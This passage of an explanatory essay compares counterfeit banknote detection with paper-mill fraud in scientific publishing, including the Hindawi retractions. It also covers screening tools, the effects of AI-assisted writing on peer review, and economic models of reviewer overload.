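| $100 note, 1 in 10,000 fake | 0.35 cents | 1.1 cents |

The careful look saves money only in the first row, where the note is valuable and fakes are fairly common. For a $100 note, the two options cost the same when 1 note in 2,100 is fake. A cashier also has more reason to check when other people do, because a fake hurts its holder only if someone else refuses it.

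Counterfeiters respond to how carefully cashiers check notes. Suppose that making and distributing 100 fake $100 notes costs $3,000, including the risk of prison. If every cashier only glances, half the fakes pass and bring in $5,000, so more people start counterfeiting. As fakes become more common, cashiers start to look carefully. If they all do, only 20 notes pass, counterfeiters lose $1,000 per batch, and some give up. The market settles when 30 of the 100 notes pass and counterfeiters just break even. At that point, two-thirds of cashiers look carefully, one-third glance, and about 1 note in 2,100 is fake.

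If a batch of fakes of the same quality became cheaper to make, cashiers would have to catch more of them to keep counterfeiting unprofitable. In the full model, counterfeiters also choose the quality of their fakes. Cheaper technology leads them to make better ones, so people try harder to detect them but may still catch a smaller proportion. That fits the rise in the share of counterfeits reaching circulation. But each counterfeiter in the model makes a fixed number of notes, so the model cannot represent the switch from large print runs to small ones.

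Checking a banknote costs very little. Their estimates for the $100 note imply that raising the chance of catching a fake by ten percentage points would cost the person accepting the note only about a fortieth of a cent. That person also has a direct reason to check, unlike a journal referee, who loses no money by accepting a bad paper.

Quercioli and Smith built the model to explain patterns they had already seen in the data, so its fit with those patterns is weak evidence. A better test uses the worn or surplus notes that commercial banks send to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve found a larger share of low-value counterfeits than of fake $20 or $50 notes, even though fake $1 and $5 notes are generally the crudest and might be expected to be caught earlier. The model predicts this result if people barely look at small notes. The $100 note was an exception, perhaps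 because banks miss more of the best fakes.

The model assumes that nobody rejects a genuine note, which is reasonable for modern dollars but not for the notes of 1815. It also assumes that people who discover they have a fake never pass it on.

### Security features as certificates

A central bank can make checking easier by adding features to its notes that people can recognize quickly but counterfeiters struggle to copy, such as raised print, watermarks and numbers that change colour. These features serve as certificates, much as digital signatures do for email. In the example above, if a new feature let cashiers catch 80% of fakes at a glance, counterfeiters would lose money on every batch and cashiers would not need to spend any money on careful checks.

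Canada came close to this in the 1970s, when it replaced its notes with multicoloured ones. The colours were easy to see, and printing them required technology that few people had. Quercioli and Smith report that the rate of passed fakes fell from its peak by 99% for the $5, $10 and $20 notes, 98% for the $50 and 93% for the $100. Measuring from the worst year exaggerates the effect somewhat. But Canada introduced the notes one at a time between 1970 and 1976, and counterfeiting of each denomination peaked within about a year of its new note's release. A general change in policing or crime probably wouldn't have produced that timing.

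The protection was temporary. In 1992 people in Canada accepted 21,200 counterfeits, and in 2006 they accepted 287,088, although the number of genuine notes had grown by only 38%, according to the Bank of Canada. Colour was no longer good evidence that a note was genuine once anyone could buy a colour printer. The count fell to 66,687 in 2009 and, according to the Bank of Canada (2025), to 22,478 in 2024. The bank issued notes with holographic stripes from 2004 and plastic notes from 2011, and it also trained retailers and worked with the police. The plastic notes came too late to explain the fall between 2006 and 2009, but several of the other measures could explain it.

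A security feature can even help a counterfeiter who learns to copy it, because people trust it and stop looking at anything else. Mihm considers these fakes the most dangerous. Central banks therefore have to keep replacing their designs. The United States redesigns its notes every seven to ten years, and the redesign that began in 1996 added about two cents to the cost of each note. Even a new design works for only a limited time. Dillistin records that a counterfeit $10 note turned up fifty days after the country introduced smaller notes in 1929.

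### Copiers that refuse to copy money

Central banks have also persuaded manufacturers to build checks into the machines that counterfeiters use. Many banknotes carry a repeated pattern of five small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed in 2002 and named the EURion constellation. Colour copiers that recognize the pattern will not copy the note. A group of central banks developed a separate system for software, and Adobe added it to its image editor Photoshop in 2003. If a user tries to open a good scan of a protected banknote, Photoshop displays a warning and does not open the scan.

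These controls stop a fake before it is made, so they require no effort from the public. They work best against casual counterfeiters with ordinary equipment. More determined counterfeiters can use older or free software without the controls, or a printing press. The controls can also hinder people with a legitimate reason to reproduce a note, such as the designer of a museum catalogue.

Nobody counts abandoned attempts, so the number of fakes these controls prevent is hard to know. The software control also came too late to explain why counterfeiting stayed rare during the first years of cheap scanning. By 2003, digital methods already accounted for about 98% of the fake $20 notes in the American data.

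### Why are fakes still rare?

The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before. That was 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest rates since the euro's launch. Canada's rate in 2024 was 9 per million, against a target of 30, according to the Bank of Canada. These rates count the fakes found in a year, while the American estimate of 1 in 10,000 is the share of all notes that are fake, so they are not directly comparable.

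Many of the fakes are poor. The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* describes notes in Germany that have "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and don't imitate any security features. The ones people accepted used to be mainly tens and twenties, but more are now fifties. This suggests that low counterfeiting rates do not come from people constantly checking their notes. When fakes are rare, people have little reason to check, as in the last row of the cashier's table, and even a bad fake can get through.

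Falling use of cash might explain part of the recent decline. If each note changes hands half as often, criminals have fewer chances to pass a fake and other people have fewer chances to find one. The number of fakes found per million notes could then fall even if the notes were no harder to copy. Currency News reports that the value of Canadian notes in circulation rose by 2% in 2024, but many of those notes may be savings that nobody spends, so people may still be using cash less. A rate per cash payment would be more informative. But falling use of cash is a poor explanation for the steep drops in 1970s Canada or the low American rate in the 1990s, because people still used cash for many everyday purchases in both periods.

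Policing also helps, though people check less when they feel protected, which may offset some of its effect. Quercioli and Smith warned in *Counterfeit $$$* (2006) that this could make law enforcement counterproductive. In their 2015 model, harsher penalties make people less careful, but the share of fakes still falls.

Counterfeiters also face a physical limit that spammers do not. The Storm botnet could deliver millions of emails a day without anyone meeting the recipients, whereas someone has to hand over each fake banknote. Passing 10,000 fake $20 notes at fifty a day would take 200 days, with a risk of arrest at each purchase. A counterfeiter can avoid this by selling in bulk, but then has to share the proceeds with the people who pass the notes. Quercioli and Smith estimate that a fake $20 note sells for at most $9.30.

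Selling online has made it easier for counterfeiters to find these buyers, but they still have to ship the notes. Canadian Coin News' *Counterfeits prevalent around the world* describes two people in Quebec who ordered fake $100 notes from an online seller abroad. Border officers intercepted a suspicious package, and police seized counterfeits with a face value of $1 million.

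## How did paper mills get past peer review?

A journal referee sees only an account of work done somewhere else, whereas a cashier can inspect the banknote itself. An editor usually sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, who spend a few unpaid hours judging whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They seldom see the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment, so they have to trust that it took place.

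According to a review of fraud cases quoted in *Addressing researcher fraud*, scientists "do not expect their colleagues to falsify their data" and so don't look for signs of it. That is reasonable if fraud is rare. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2002 survey of US-funded scientists in which at most 0.5% admitted falsifying data in the previous three years. People under-report their own misconduct, but even at several times that rate, a referee who demanded every dataset would mostly be checking honest work. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-grade papers or authorship on them, exploited scientists' trust in their colleagues.

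### What a paper mill sells

Many universities and hospitals count publications when they hire or promote people, including doctors with little time or training for research. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, had someone else write one, or written one for someone else. Paper mills' customers usually need to publish in a journal listed in Scopus or Web of Science, two databases that employers use to decide which journals count.

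A mill keeps its costs down by reusing material. In one common template, a paper reports that a certain RNA molecule promotes a certain cancer, and the mill can swap the molecule and the cancer without changing much else. Retractions are unusually common in fields that suit such templates. Richardson and colleagues found that the retraction rate for papers on microRNAs and cancer peaked at about 4%, compared with about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Both fields had similar correction rates, so closer scrutiny of one is unlikely to explain the gap.

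Mills also reuse images. Richardson and colleagues gathered reports of duplicated images from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and linked any two papers that shared an image. After they dropped groups of fewer than 30 papers, the network contained 2,213 papers. It divided into clusters, and in nearly every cluster the papers had appeared around the same time with the same few publishers, as one would expect if mills draw on a bank of images and place papers in batches.

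The mill then sells places on the author list, at prices that depend partly on how often other papers cite the journal, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 1*. Brokers also sell acceptance. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), for example, guarantees publication in a list of journals that grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One listed journal, which covers HIV/AIDS care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

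A paper mill cannot guarantee acceptance if the referees are honest. Many journals invite authors to suggest referees, so a mill can supply names with email addresses that it controls and write the reviews itself. Researchers can also form a ring and approve one another's papers. The most useful accomplice is an editor, who chooses the referees and decides whether to accept the paper.

### A few editors and many retractions

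The journal PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, which let Richardson and colleagues look for such accomplices among 18,329 editors and 276,956 papers. They calculated how many retractions each editor would have by chance, given how many papers the editor accepted each year and the journal's retraction rate for that year. They flagged editors whose totals were far higher. They ran the same test on papers with PubPeer comments, which are mostly critical, and looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often.

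These tests identified 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total. Those editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of the 702 it had retracted. The journal had therefore retracted about 210 of the 3,600 papers they handled, or 6%, compared with 0.2% of those handled by other editors.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers chose many of these editors for their high retraction rates. A journal that finds one bad paper is also likely to investigate the same editor's other papers. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group of editors in four countries sent most of their own submissions to each other between 2020 and 2023, and the journal has retracted more than half of the papers they accepted. The study can't show whether mills paid them or they were doing each other favours.

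### How fast is the problem growing?

To measure growth, Richardson and colleagues combined several specialists' lists of suspected mill papers, for a total of 32,786. The specialists had found these papers by searching manually and with software for text and other content that unrelated papers should not share.

| Type of paper | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific papers | 15 years | 5% |
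| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |

At these rates, suspected mill papers increase sixteenfold in six years, while retractions increase about 3.5-fold. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that the researchers could match to a publication record. The study projects that only about a quarter will ever be retracted.

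The number of suspected papers surely understates the number of fakes, because it includes only those that someone noticed. Richardson and colleagues report that experts agree the vast majority of mill papers remain undetected. The growth rate is less certain. If people search harder each year, they will find more fakes even if the mills produce no more, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud may have existed for longer than their data suggest. The doubling time of 1.5 years therefore applies only to suspected papers, and the true figure for all mill papers could be longer or shorter.

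Estimates of the mills' share of the literature vary widely. De Gruyter Brill's *Fighting Paper Mills* mentions estimates of 1 to 3% of all scholarly output. Lagidze's *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research* (2026) reports that the share of cancer research papers with signs of mill origin rose from about one in a hundred in the early 2000s to nearly one in six in 2022. Such signs don't prove fraud, because a tool that wrongly flagged 5% of honest papers would flag about one in 20 even in a field with no mills.

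### The takeover of Hindawi's special issues

The publisher Wiley bought a smaller company, Hindawi, in January 2021 for almost $300 million, according to the pseudonymous investigator Parashorea tomentella in *Hindawi Garbage Sorting System, Based on Citations* (2023). Hindawi's journals were free to read, and authors paid a fee for each accepted paper. Hindawi therefore earned money from every fake paper it published, at least until someone noticed, unlike a cashier, who loses money by accepting a counterfeit note.

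Much of its growth came from special issues, collections of papers on one theme. An outside researcher, the guest editor, proposes the theme, invites papers and oversees their review. One Hindawi journal, *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, had published about 200 papers a year. It published 2,429 in part of 2022, largely through special issues, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022).

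In *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (Flintoft, MacCallum and colleagues, 2023), five Wiley employees describe how mills took over these issues. A mill would supply a guest editor by inventing an academic, stealing a real one's identity or paying a real one. The guest editor proposed a theme broad enough to fit almost any paper. The mill then submitted fabricated papers, or charged real authors for a quick route to publication. Its own referees wrote the reviews, and the guest editor accepted the papers.

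A professor used a former student's identity and email account to edit special issues of two journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. For Better Science's *Welcome agent cooperate with us* (2024) describes a broker who advertised on Facebook for 100 papers to fill a special issue four months before its deadline. A large research database had no entry under the name of the issue's lead editor.

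Recruiting more honest referees would not have solved this. If each caught 60% of fakes and worked independently, two would catch 84% and three would catch 94%. But if the mill's editor chooses the referees, the honest ones never see the paper and so catch none of the fakes.

Hindawi did check its guest editors, partly with outside databases that many publishers use to find and vet referees. But Flintoft and colleagues found that members of the rings were "deeply embedded" in those databases too. Some of the databases rank referees by how many reviews they have completed, so a fake referee who approves many papers looks especially reliable.

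Hindawi began to uncover the scheme in April 2022, when a journal's chief editor raised concerns about one special issue. Its staff looked at who had reviewed which papers and found the same people active in other journals. A few people had written a great many reviews, some reviewers had returned theirs extremely quickly, and some reviews contained identical text. In September 2022 the company announced 511 retractions across 16 journals based on reviewer activity alone, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). In October Hindawi stopped publishing special issues for three months.

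Hindawi had thousands more papers to check. At least two people assessed each one, with a third if they disagreed. They looked for incoherent text, irrelevant citations, topics outside the journal's scope and signs of manipulated review. Each paper received a score, and Hindawi retracted those above a threshold because it could no longer vouch for how they had been reviewed. It did not try to prove that the data were fake, which would have taken far longer. Hindawi could therefore also retract an honest author's paper if it had passed through a corrupt special issue.

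Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). If each paper had two assessors, those papers alone would have required 16,000 assessments. A Wiley spokesperson later put the total at more than 11,300 over two years, according to an article from The Register that Currier reposted.

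The company that runs Web of Science removed 19 Hindawi journals from its index in March 2023. Wiley later closed four Hindawi journals that it considered heavily compromised, then dropped the Hindawi name. It expected to lose $35 to $40 million in revenue that financial year, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023). That was under 4% of the $1.04 billion that Wiley's research business took in that year. Most of the loss came from publishing fewer papers, which gives some idea of how much Wiley had been earning by accepting them.

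### Screening, volunteers and delisting

Publishers now try to catch mill papers before they reach a referee, partly by looking for reused images. A study of more than 20,000 papers from 1995 to 2014 found inappropriate duplication in 3.8%, and at least half of those cases looked deliberate. But papers often aren't retracted after a duplicate is found. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers in Richardson and colleagues' image network. Image generators also make this method less effective, because a newly generated picture has no duplicate to find.

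Another method is to search for "tortured phrases". To get past plagiarism detectors, some mills run copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms, so "artificial intelligence" might become "counterfeit consciousness". A computer can find known phrases almost instantly. Richardson and colleagues examined nearly 20,000 conferences run by IEEE, an engineering organization, and found 183 with unusually many papers containing tortured phrases. At least seven conference series had this problem every year they ran, which suggests that the organizers were careless or complicit. Language models can reword text without producing such odd phrases, so the method will probably catch fewer new papers than old ones.

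A single publisher sees only the manuscripts sent to it, so more than 35 publishers share a screening system called the STM Integrity Hub. It combines 15 tools and finds about 1,000 suspect papers among 125,000 submissions a month, or 0.8%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*. Wiley's own service flagged 10 to 13% of about 10,000 manuscripts a month in a 2024 trial, according to Journalology's *Detecting paper mills*. The two systems cover different journals and may count suspects differently. Neither figure measures how many flagged papers were fake or how many fakes got through. These tools generally leave the decision to people, so at Wiley's rate someone would have to look at more than 1,000 flagged manuscripts every month.

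Volunteers have found many of the fakes that publishers missed. PubPeer had comments on 105,325 papers by February 2024, and Hindawi's investigators used a volunteer's spreadsheet with 6,666 entries. Some volunteers have been threatened with legal action.

Databases can also delist a journal, which gives customers less reason to pay to publish in it. Scopus later delisted 13 of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA had advertised in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its journals. Scopus was therefore targeting the right journals, but in May 2021 ARDA replaced a group of delisted journals on its website with new ones. Scopus and Web of Science each delist around 100 journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers. A Hindawi executive warned in 2022 that closing a ring at one publisher "can simply move the problem to others."

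Delisting a journal also leaves its old papers in place. Web of Science put *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025, but the journal was still reviewing its past papers in October 2026, when it retracted 119, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Meanwhile, other people may rely on such papers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, which found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them.

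### Papers mined from public health data

A paper based on real data can also be nearly worthless. NHANES, a large US health survey, publishes thousands of measurements on its participants, and anyone can test whether one of these measurements is associated with a disease. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Tulsi Suchak and colleagues found an average of four papers of this type a year from 2014 to 2021, then 190 in the first ten months of 2024.

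Suppose a mill tests 10,000 pairs of measurements and diseases, of which 100 have a real connection. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 495 of the other 9,900 pairs will appear connected by chance. If the tests detect 80 of the real connections, only 80 of the roughly 575 publishable findings, or 14%, are true. When the mill submits a paper on any one of these findings, a referee who downloads the data and repeats the analysis will get the same result. The paper will look fine because the referee doesn't see the thousands of other tests.

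Language models make such papers easier to write and copy. Researchers found more than 400 "copycat" papers in 112 journals over four and a half years and showed that AI-written versions of existing studies could evade plagiarism checks, according to Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI*.

Several publishers tightened their rules in 2025. Frontiers, for example, began asking authors who rely on a public health dataset to confirm their finding with independent data. In the example above, about 25 of the 495 chance findings and 64 of the 80 real ones would pass a second test of the same kind, so the share of true findings would rise from 14% to 72%. The rule also makes each paper more expensive to produce. But a researcher studying a rare disease may have no second dataset to use.

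In the *PLOS Medicine* editorial *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) argue that authors should share their data as a defence against fraud. Sharing data makes it harder to invent an experiment, but it does little against a mill that uses data that are already public. The new rules have not ended the problem. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) still listed a story about AI flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research.

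### Changing what researchers are paid for

In Sami's *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, says to "follow the money." He argues that bad behaviour is unsurprising when a whole career depends on how often someone publishes and is cited. On this view, better screening will only make mills adapt, as ARDA did, because their customers will still need papers.

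The incentive to buy a paper can be strong even when the risk of retraction is high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor pays $1,000 for authorship of a paper that leads to a promotion worth $10,000. If journals retract a quarter of such papers, and the doctor then loses the promotion, buying a paper still brings an average gain of $6,500. Journals would have to retract 90% of them before the purchase stopped being worthwhile. A 2018 model of research funding, *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure*, gives a similar result. With its standard settings, funders would have to detect about 77% of fraud before the share of money going to dishonest researchers started to shrink.

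Harsher punishment could help even when fewer fake papers are detected. If a retraction also cost the doctor $50,000 in fines or lost earnings, buying a paper would lose $6,000 on average even if only a quarter of bought papers were retracted. But the doctor's employer often has to investigate, and it may not want a scandal. Richardson and colleagues therefore want independent bodies to handle detection, investigation and punishment separately.

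The more direct solution is to stop rewarding the number of papers. In 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying cash bonuses for papers and to rely less on publication counts. The flood of fake papers at Hindawi, which Parashorea tomentella linked to Chinese mills, came afterwards. This doesn't prove that the policy failed, since universities are slow to change how they promote staff and there might otherwise have been even more fakes.

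Employers count papers because counting is easy. A hospital choosing among 200 doctors can count their papers in an afternoon, but reading five papers by each doctor, at two hours a paper, would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The hospital could stop requiring papers from doctors who don't do research and judge their treatment of patients instead. But a university hospital that does this alone may fall in rankings that count publications, so it has a reason to wait until other hospitals do it.

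## What does AI-assisted writing do to peer review?

Paper mills add to referees' work, and so do ordinary researchers who write faster. A language model can draft a paper, correct its English and write the code for its analysis, but a journal still needs referees to read the result.

Submissions are rising quickly. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects the publishers' own figures. Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, and Springer Nature's rose by over 30% to 3.1 million. Submissions to arXiv grew by 14%, from 248,823 to 284,486. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by 4 to 6% a year. The publishers' totals exaggerate the number of new papers, because a paper that three journals reject counts at least three times. But growth has also sped up on ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals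 use. Its general manager reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before.

Reviewers accepted 43% of ScholarOne invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Editors more than doubled the number of invitations over that period, so the number accepted rose by at least 2%. The pool of reviewers grew by 54%, which suggests that the average reviewer agreed to perhaps a third fewer reviews. The decline started long before ChatGPT. At six ecology and evolution journals that Achim cites, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

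For every 100 invitations to review, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, according to Silverchair, the company that runs ScholarOne. The company argues that editors often ask the wrong people, and that invitations work best when the editor already knows the reviewer.

More submissions won't necessarily overload reviewers if they come from new researchers, who can also review. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of a research community, population growth produced many more submissions, but each active reviewer still wrote about two reviews. But when an established author doubles their output, submissions increase without adding a reviewer. Both kinds of growth are under way in mathematics, where Nee and colleagues found that the total number of authors grew and the share of author names with at least five arXiv papers in eight months rose from 2.45%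 in 2025 to 3.80% in 2026.

### Do authors write more with language models?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and used the differences in wording to detect AI help in later ones. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed signs of AI help, and compared adopters' output before and after that point with the output of similar non-adopters.

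The output of authors who adopted language models rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. When authors were grouped by name and location, the increases ranged from 24% for those on arXiv with Caucasian names who worked in English-speaking countries to 89% for those on bioRxiv with Asian names who worked in Asia. This pattern makes sense if the models save the most time for people writing in a second language.

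The study can't prove that the models caused the increase. Someone who posts many papers has more chances to trigger the detector, so an author may appear to adopt AI just when they would have been productive anyway. On the other hand, the data end in June 2024, and later models can do far more of the work.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still indicates a good paper. They measured complexity by the length of words and sentences, and used publication in a journal or conference as a rough measure of merit. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Complex prose used to require some command of the subject, but it no longer does. The researchers worry that editors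 will rely more on an author's reputation or university instead, which would hurt many of the people the models help most.

### What happened at one journal

In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues studied *Organization Science*, a management journal they help edit. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. The researchers used a detector called Pangram to score each abstract for signs of AI writing. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

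| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 12% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3% |

Light use of AI made no clear difference, but papers with heavy use did much worse. Most of the gap came from the editors' first reading. Among reviewed papers that received a decision, editors invited revisions of 15% in the bottom row and 23% in the top row.

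AI may not have made these papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision, which suggests that authors with weaker papers simply use AI more. Incentives seem to matter too. In 2005, a ranking began to count papers in prestigious journals, and some business schools then published much more in them. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from these schools rose more than those from similar schools, by about one extra submission per school each year.

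The journal kept up by recruiting more volunteers. It increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A single journal can do this, but if every journal tries, they will compete for the same people.

### Are reviews getting thinner?

Reviewers also save time with language models. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used AI for some part of the work, which could range from tidying a sentence to writing the whole report. Ma cites a more troubling finding, reported in *Nature*, that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at one major AI conference.

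Gartenberg and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing said more about theory and less about data. These reviews had no measurable effect on the editors' decisions, perhaps because editors discounted them and relied on the other reviews or their own reading. If so, a reviewer who saves time by using AI passes some of the work on to the editor.

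Referees also miss errors that they could find easily. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. At least 50 contained fabricated references, although three to five experts had reviewed each one. The 300 papers may not be typical of the conference, and a referee can miss a fake reference and still judge the argument well. Looking up 50 references at a minute each takes most of an hour, and a referee who trusts the author has little reason to do it. Publishers could have a program look them up instead.

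Better error checks won't stop a flood of sound papers that few people need. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, describe an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies, with code and data, in twelve weeks. In blind comparisons with recent papers by people, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Someone still has to decide which of them deserve attention. (A later section examines how accurately AI systems can review papers.)

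### How cheaper papers can reduce verified knowledge

Achim's model shows how cheap production could do harm even if the number of papers stayed the same. It has three steps:

1. Each researcher knows how good their own project is and chooses the paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is.
2. The editor can see a paper's scope but not its underlying quality. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope.
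3. Reviewers decide how much time to volunteer, based on how much an average hour of reviewing contributes to science.

The outcome that matters is verified knowledge, the scientific contribution that review can be expected to establish. An extra hour of reviewing establishes more when the researcher is strong, so the editor would like to give strong researchers more of it. But if the editor rewards broad papers with more valuable reviews, weak researchers may write broad papers too. They will hold back only if:

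gain from getting the strong researcher's review ≤ extra cost of producing the broader paper

Suppose, using invented units, that a weak researcher would gain 10 by imitating a strong one, but that the broader paper this requires takes 12 more units of effort. The weak researcher therefore writes the narrower paper. If AI cuts the extra effort to 3, imitation becomes worthwhile. The editor can demand even broader papers from strong researchers until imitation again takes too much effort, but reviewers then have to check the additional material. The editor can also reduce the gain from imitation to 3 by giving strong papers less scrutiny and weak papers more, or can stop distinguishing between them. Reviewers establish less with their time under all three options.

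Achim proves that once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier can't improve the editor's results and may worsen them, even under the best editorial policy. At that point, the editor only has to stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones. A policy that does this when papers are very easy to produce would also have done it when they were slightly harder to produce. The editor could therefore have used the same policy earlier, with the same reviewers, and done at least as well.

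Reviewers then add to the loss by spending less time on reviews. They volunteer to contribute to science, so they give less time when an hour achieves less. Suppose that 10% more reviewing time yields about 5% more verified knowledge, and that each additional hour is harder to spare than the last, by the same amount each time. If AI-assisted writing causes a 10% drop in the knowledge that a fixed amount of reviewing can verify, the total loss after reviewers cut back is about 13%.

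The theorem shows that beyond some level of technology, verified knowledge and reviewing time can only stay the same or fall. It doesn't establish whether science has reached that level. It assumes that AI lets people produce a paper of any given scope with almost no effort, but doesn't make checking faster or reviewers' time less valuable. It also assumes that the time needed to verify a paper grows without limit as its scope broadens, and that the editor can't see quality directly. If the editor could see quality, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge in the model. Better checking tools would also increase what reviewers can establish.

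The most doubtful assumption is that deeper review always benefits researchers by establishing more of their contribution. An author who mainly needs another publication may prefer a referee who reads quickly. In that case, deep review would deter weak authors, and the editor could give more of it to ambitious papers without encouraging weak authors to imitate them.

Society can be better off even when the amount of verified knowledge falls. Suppose the value of that knowledge drops from 100 to 95 while the cost of writing papers drops from 40 to 10. Value minus cost then rises from 60 to 85, and reviewers also have more time for their own work. With different numbers the total could fall, so Achim draws no general conclusion about welfare.

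### How volume alone can do harm

Achim's model has no flood of submissions, but in an earlier model by Bergstrom and Gross (2025), a flood alone is enough to put peer review at risk. *PLOS Biology* published their paper, *Will anyone review this paper?*, in 2026 as *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. In the model, a prestigious journal has a fixed number of places, authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and submitting takes time. If acceptance is worth five times as much to an author as the time spent submitting, the author submits whenever the chance of success is at least 20%. Most people with weak papers therefore don't submit them, which saves reviewers a great deal of work.

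If submissions rise, editors have to give their best reviewers more work or turn to less suitable ones, so decisions become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of getting in by luck, so more of them are submitted, which adds to the workload and makes reviews worse again. Bergstrom and Gross think this cycle is unlikely to continue until everyone submits everything. They also found that less accurate reviewing doesn't always lower the quality of what the journal publishes. The clearest harm is to reviewers, who have more to read.

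The cycle depends on reviews getting worse as volume grows, but a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, provides some evidence against this. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) reports that reviewers in that experiment disagreed as often as in an earlier one, despite five times as many submissions. A growing conference can recruit more reviewers, though, so this doesn't show what happens when the number of reviewers stays fixed.

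### Fees, quotas and other limits

The two models differ on the simplest remedy, a flat submission fee. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, a fee, like any added burden on submitting, discourages authors with little chance of success. In Achim's, a flat fee can keep some people from submitting at all, but it does nothing to stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones, because it is the same for narrow and broad papers. A fee that rises with scope would discourage this imitation, but a journal would need a measure of scope that authors couldn't easily game.

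Existing submission fees are mostly flat. Achim cites a survey of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged one, and the median fee was $143. An author with a 3% chance of acceptance would still pay that if acceptance were worth more than about $4,800, as it easily could be where jobs depend on publications. The same fee could stop a researcher in a poor country from submitting a good paper. Journals could waive the fee for such researchers, but would then have to check who qualifies.

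Journals could also let authors pay for the reviewing time they use. In Achim's model, the total benefit to society would then rise as papers became easier to produce. But paying reviewers by the hour or by the report doesn't reward them for being careful.

A quota limits how many papers each person may submit. It makes authors choose their best work and costs poor researchers no money. It also limits established authors who write more papers without bringing in new reviewers. But in Nee and colleagues' data, a limit of four papers in eight months would have directly affected only 3.8% of mathematics authors in 2026. A stricter limit would affect more people, including productive researchers whose papers are all good. Journals would also have to share records, or authors could submit elsewhere. A paper mill could get around the limit by inventing more names.

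*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* examines a cruder limit, a lottery that discards some papers before review. If reviewers judge papers much more accurately when they have fewer to review, that gain can outweigh the random loss of a few good papers. But authors whose papers are discarded may submit them to another journal, so the lottery would work best if many journals used it together.

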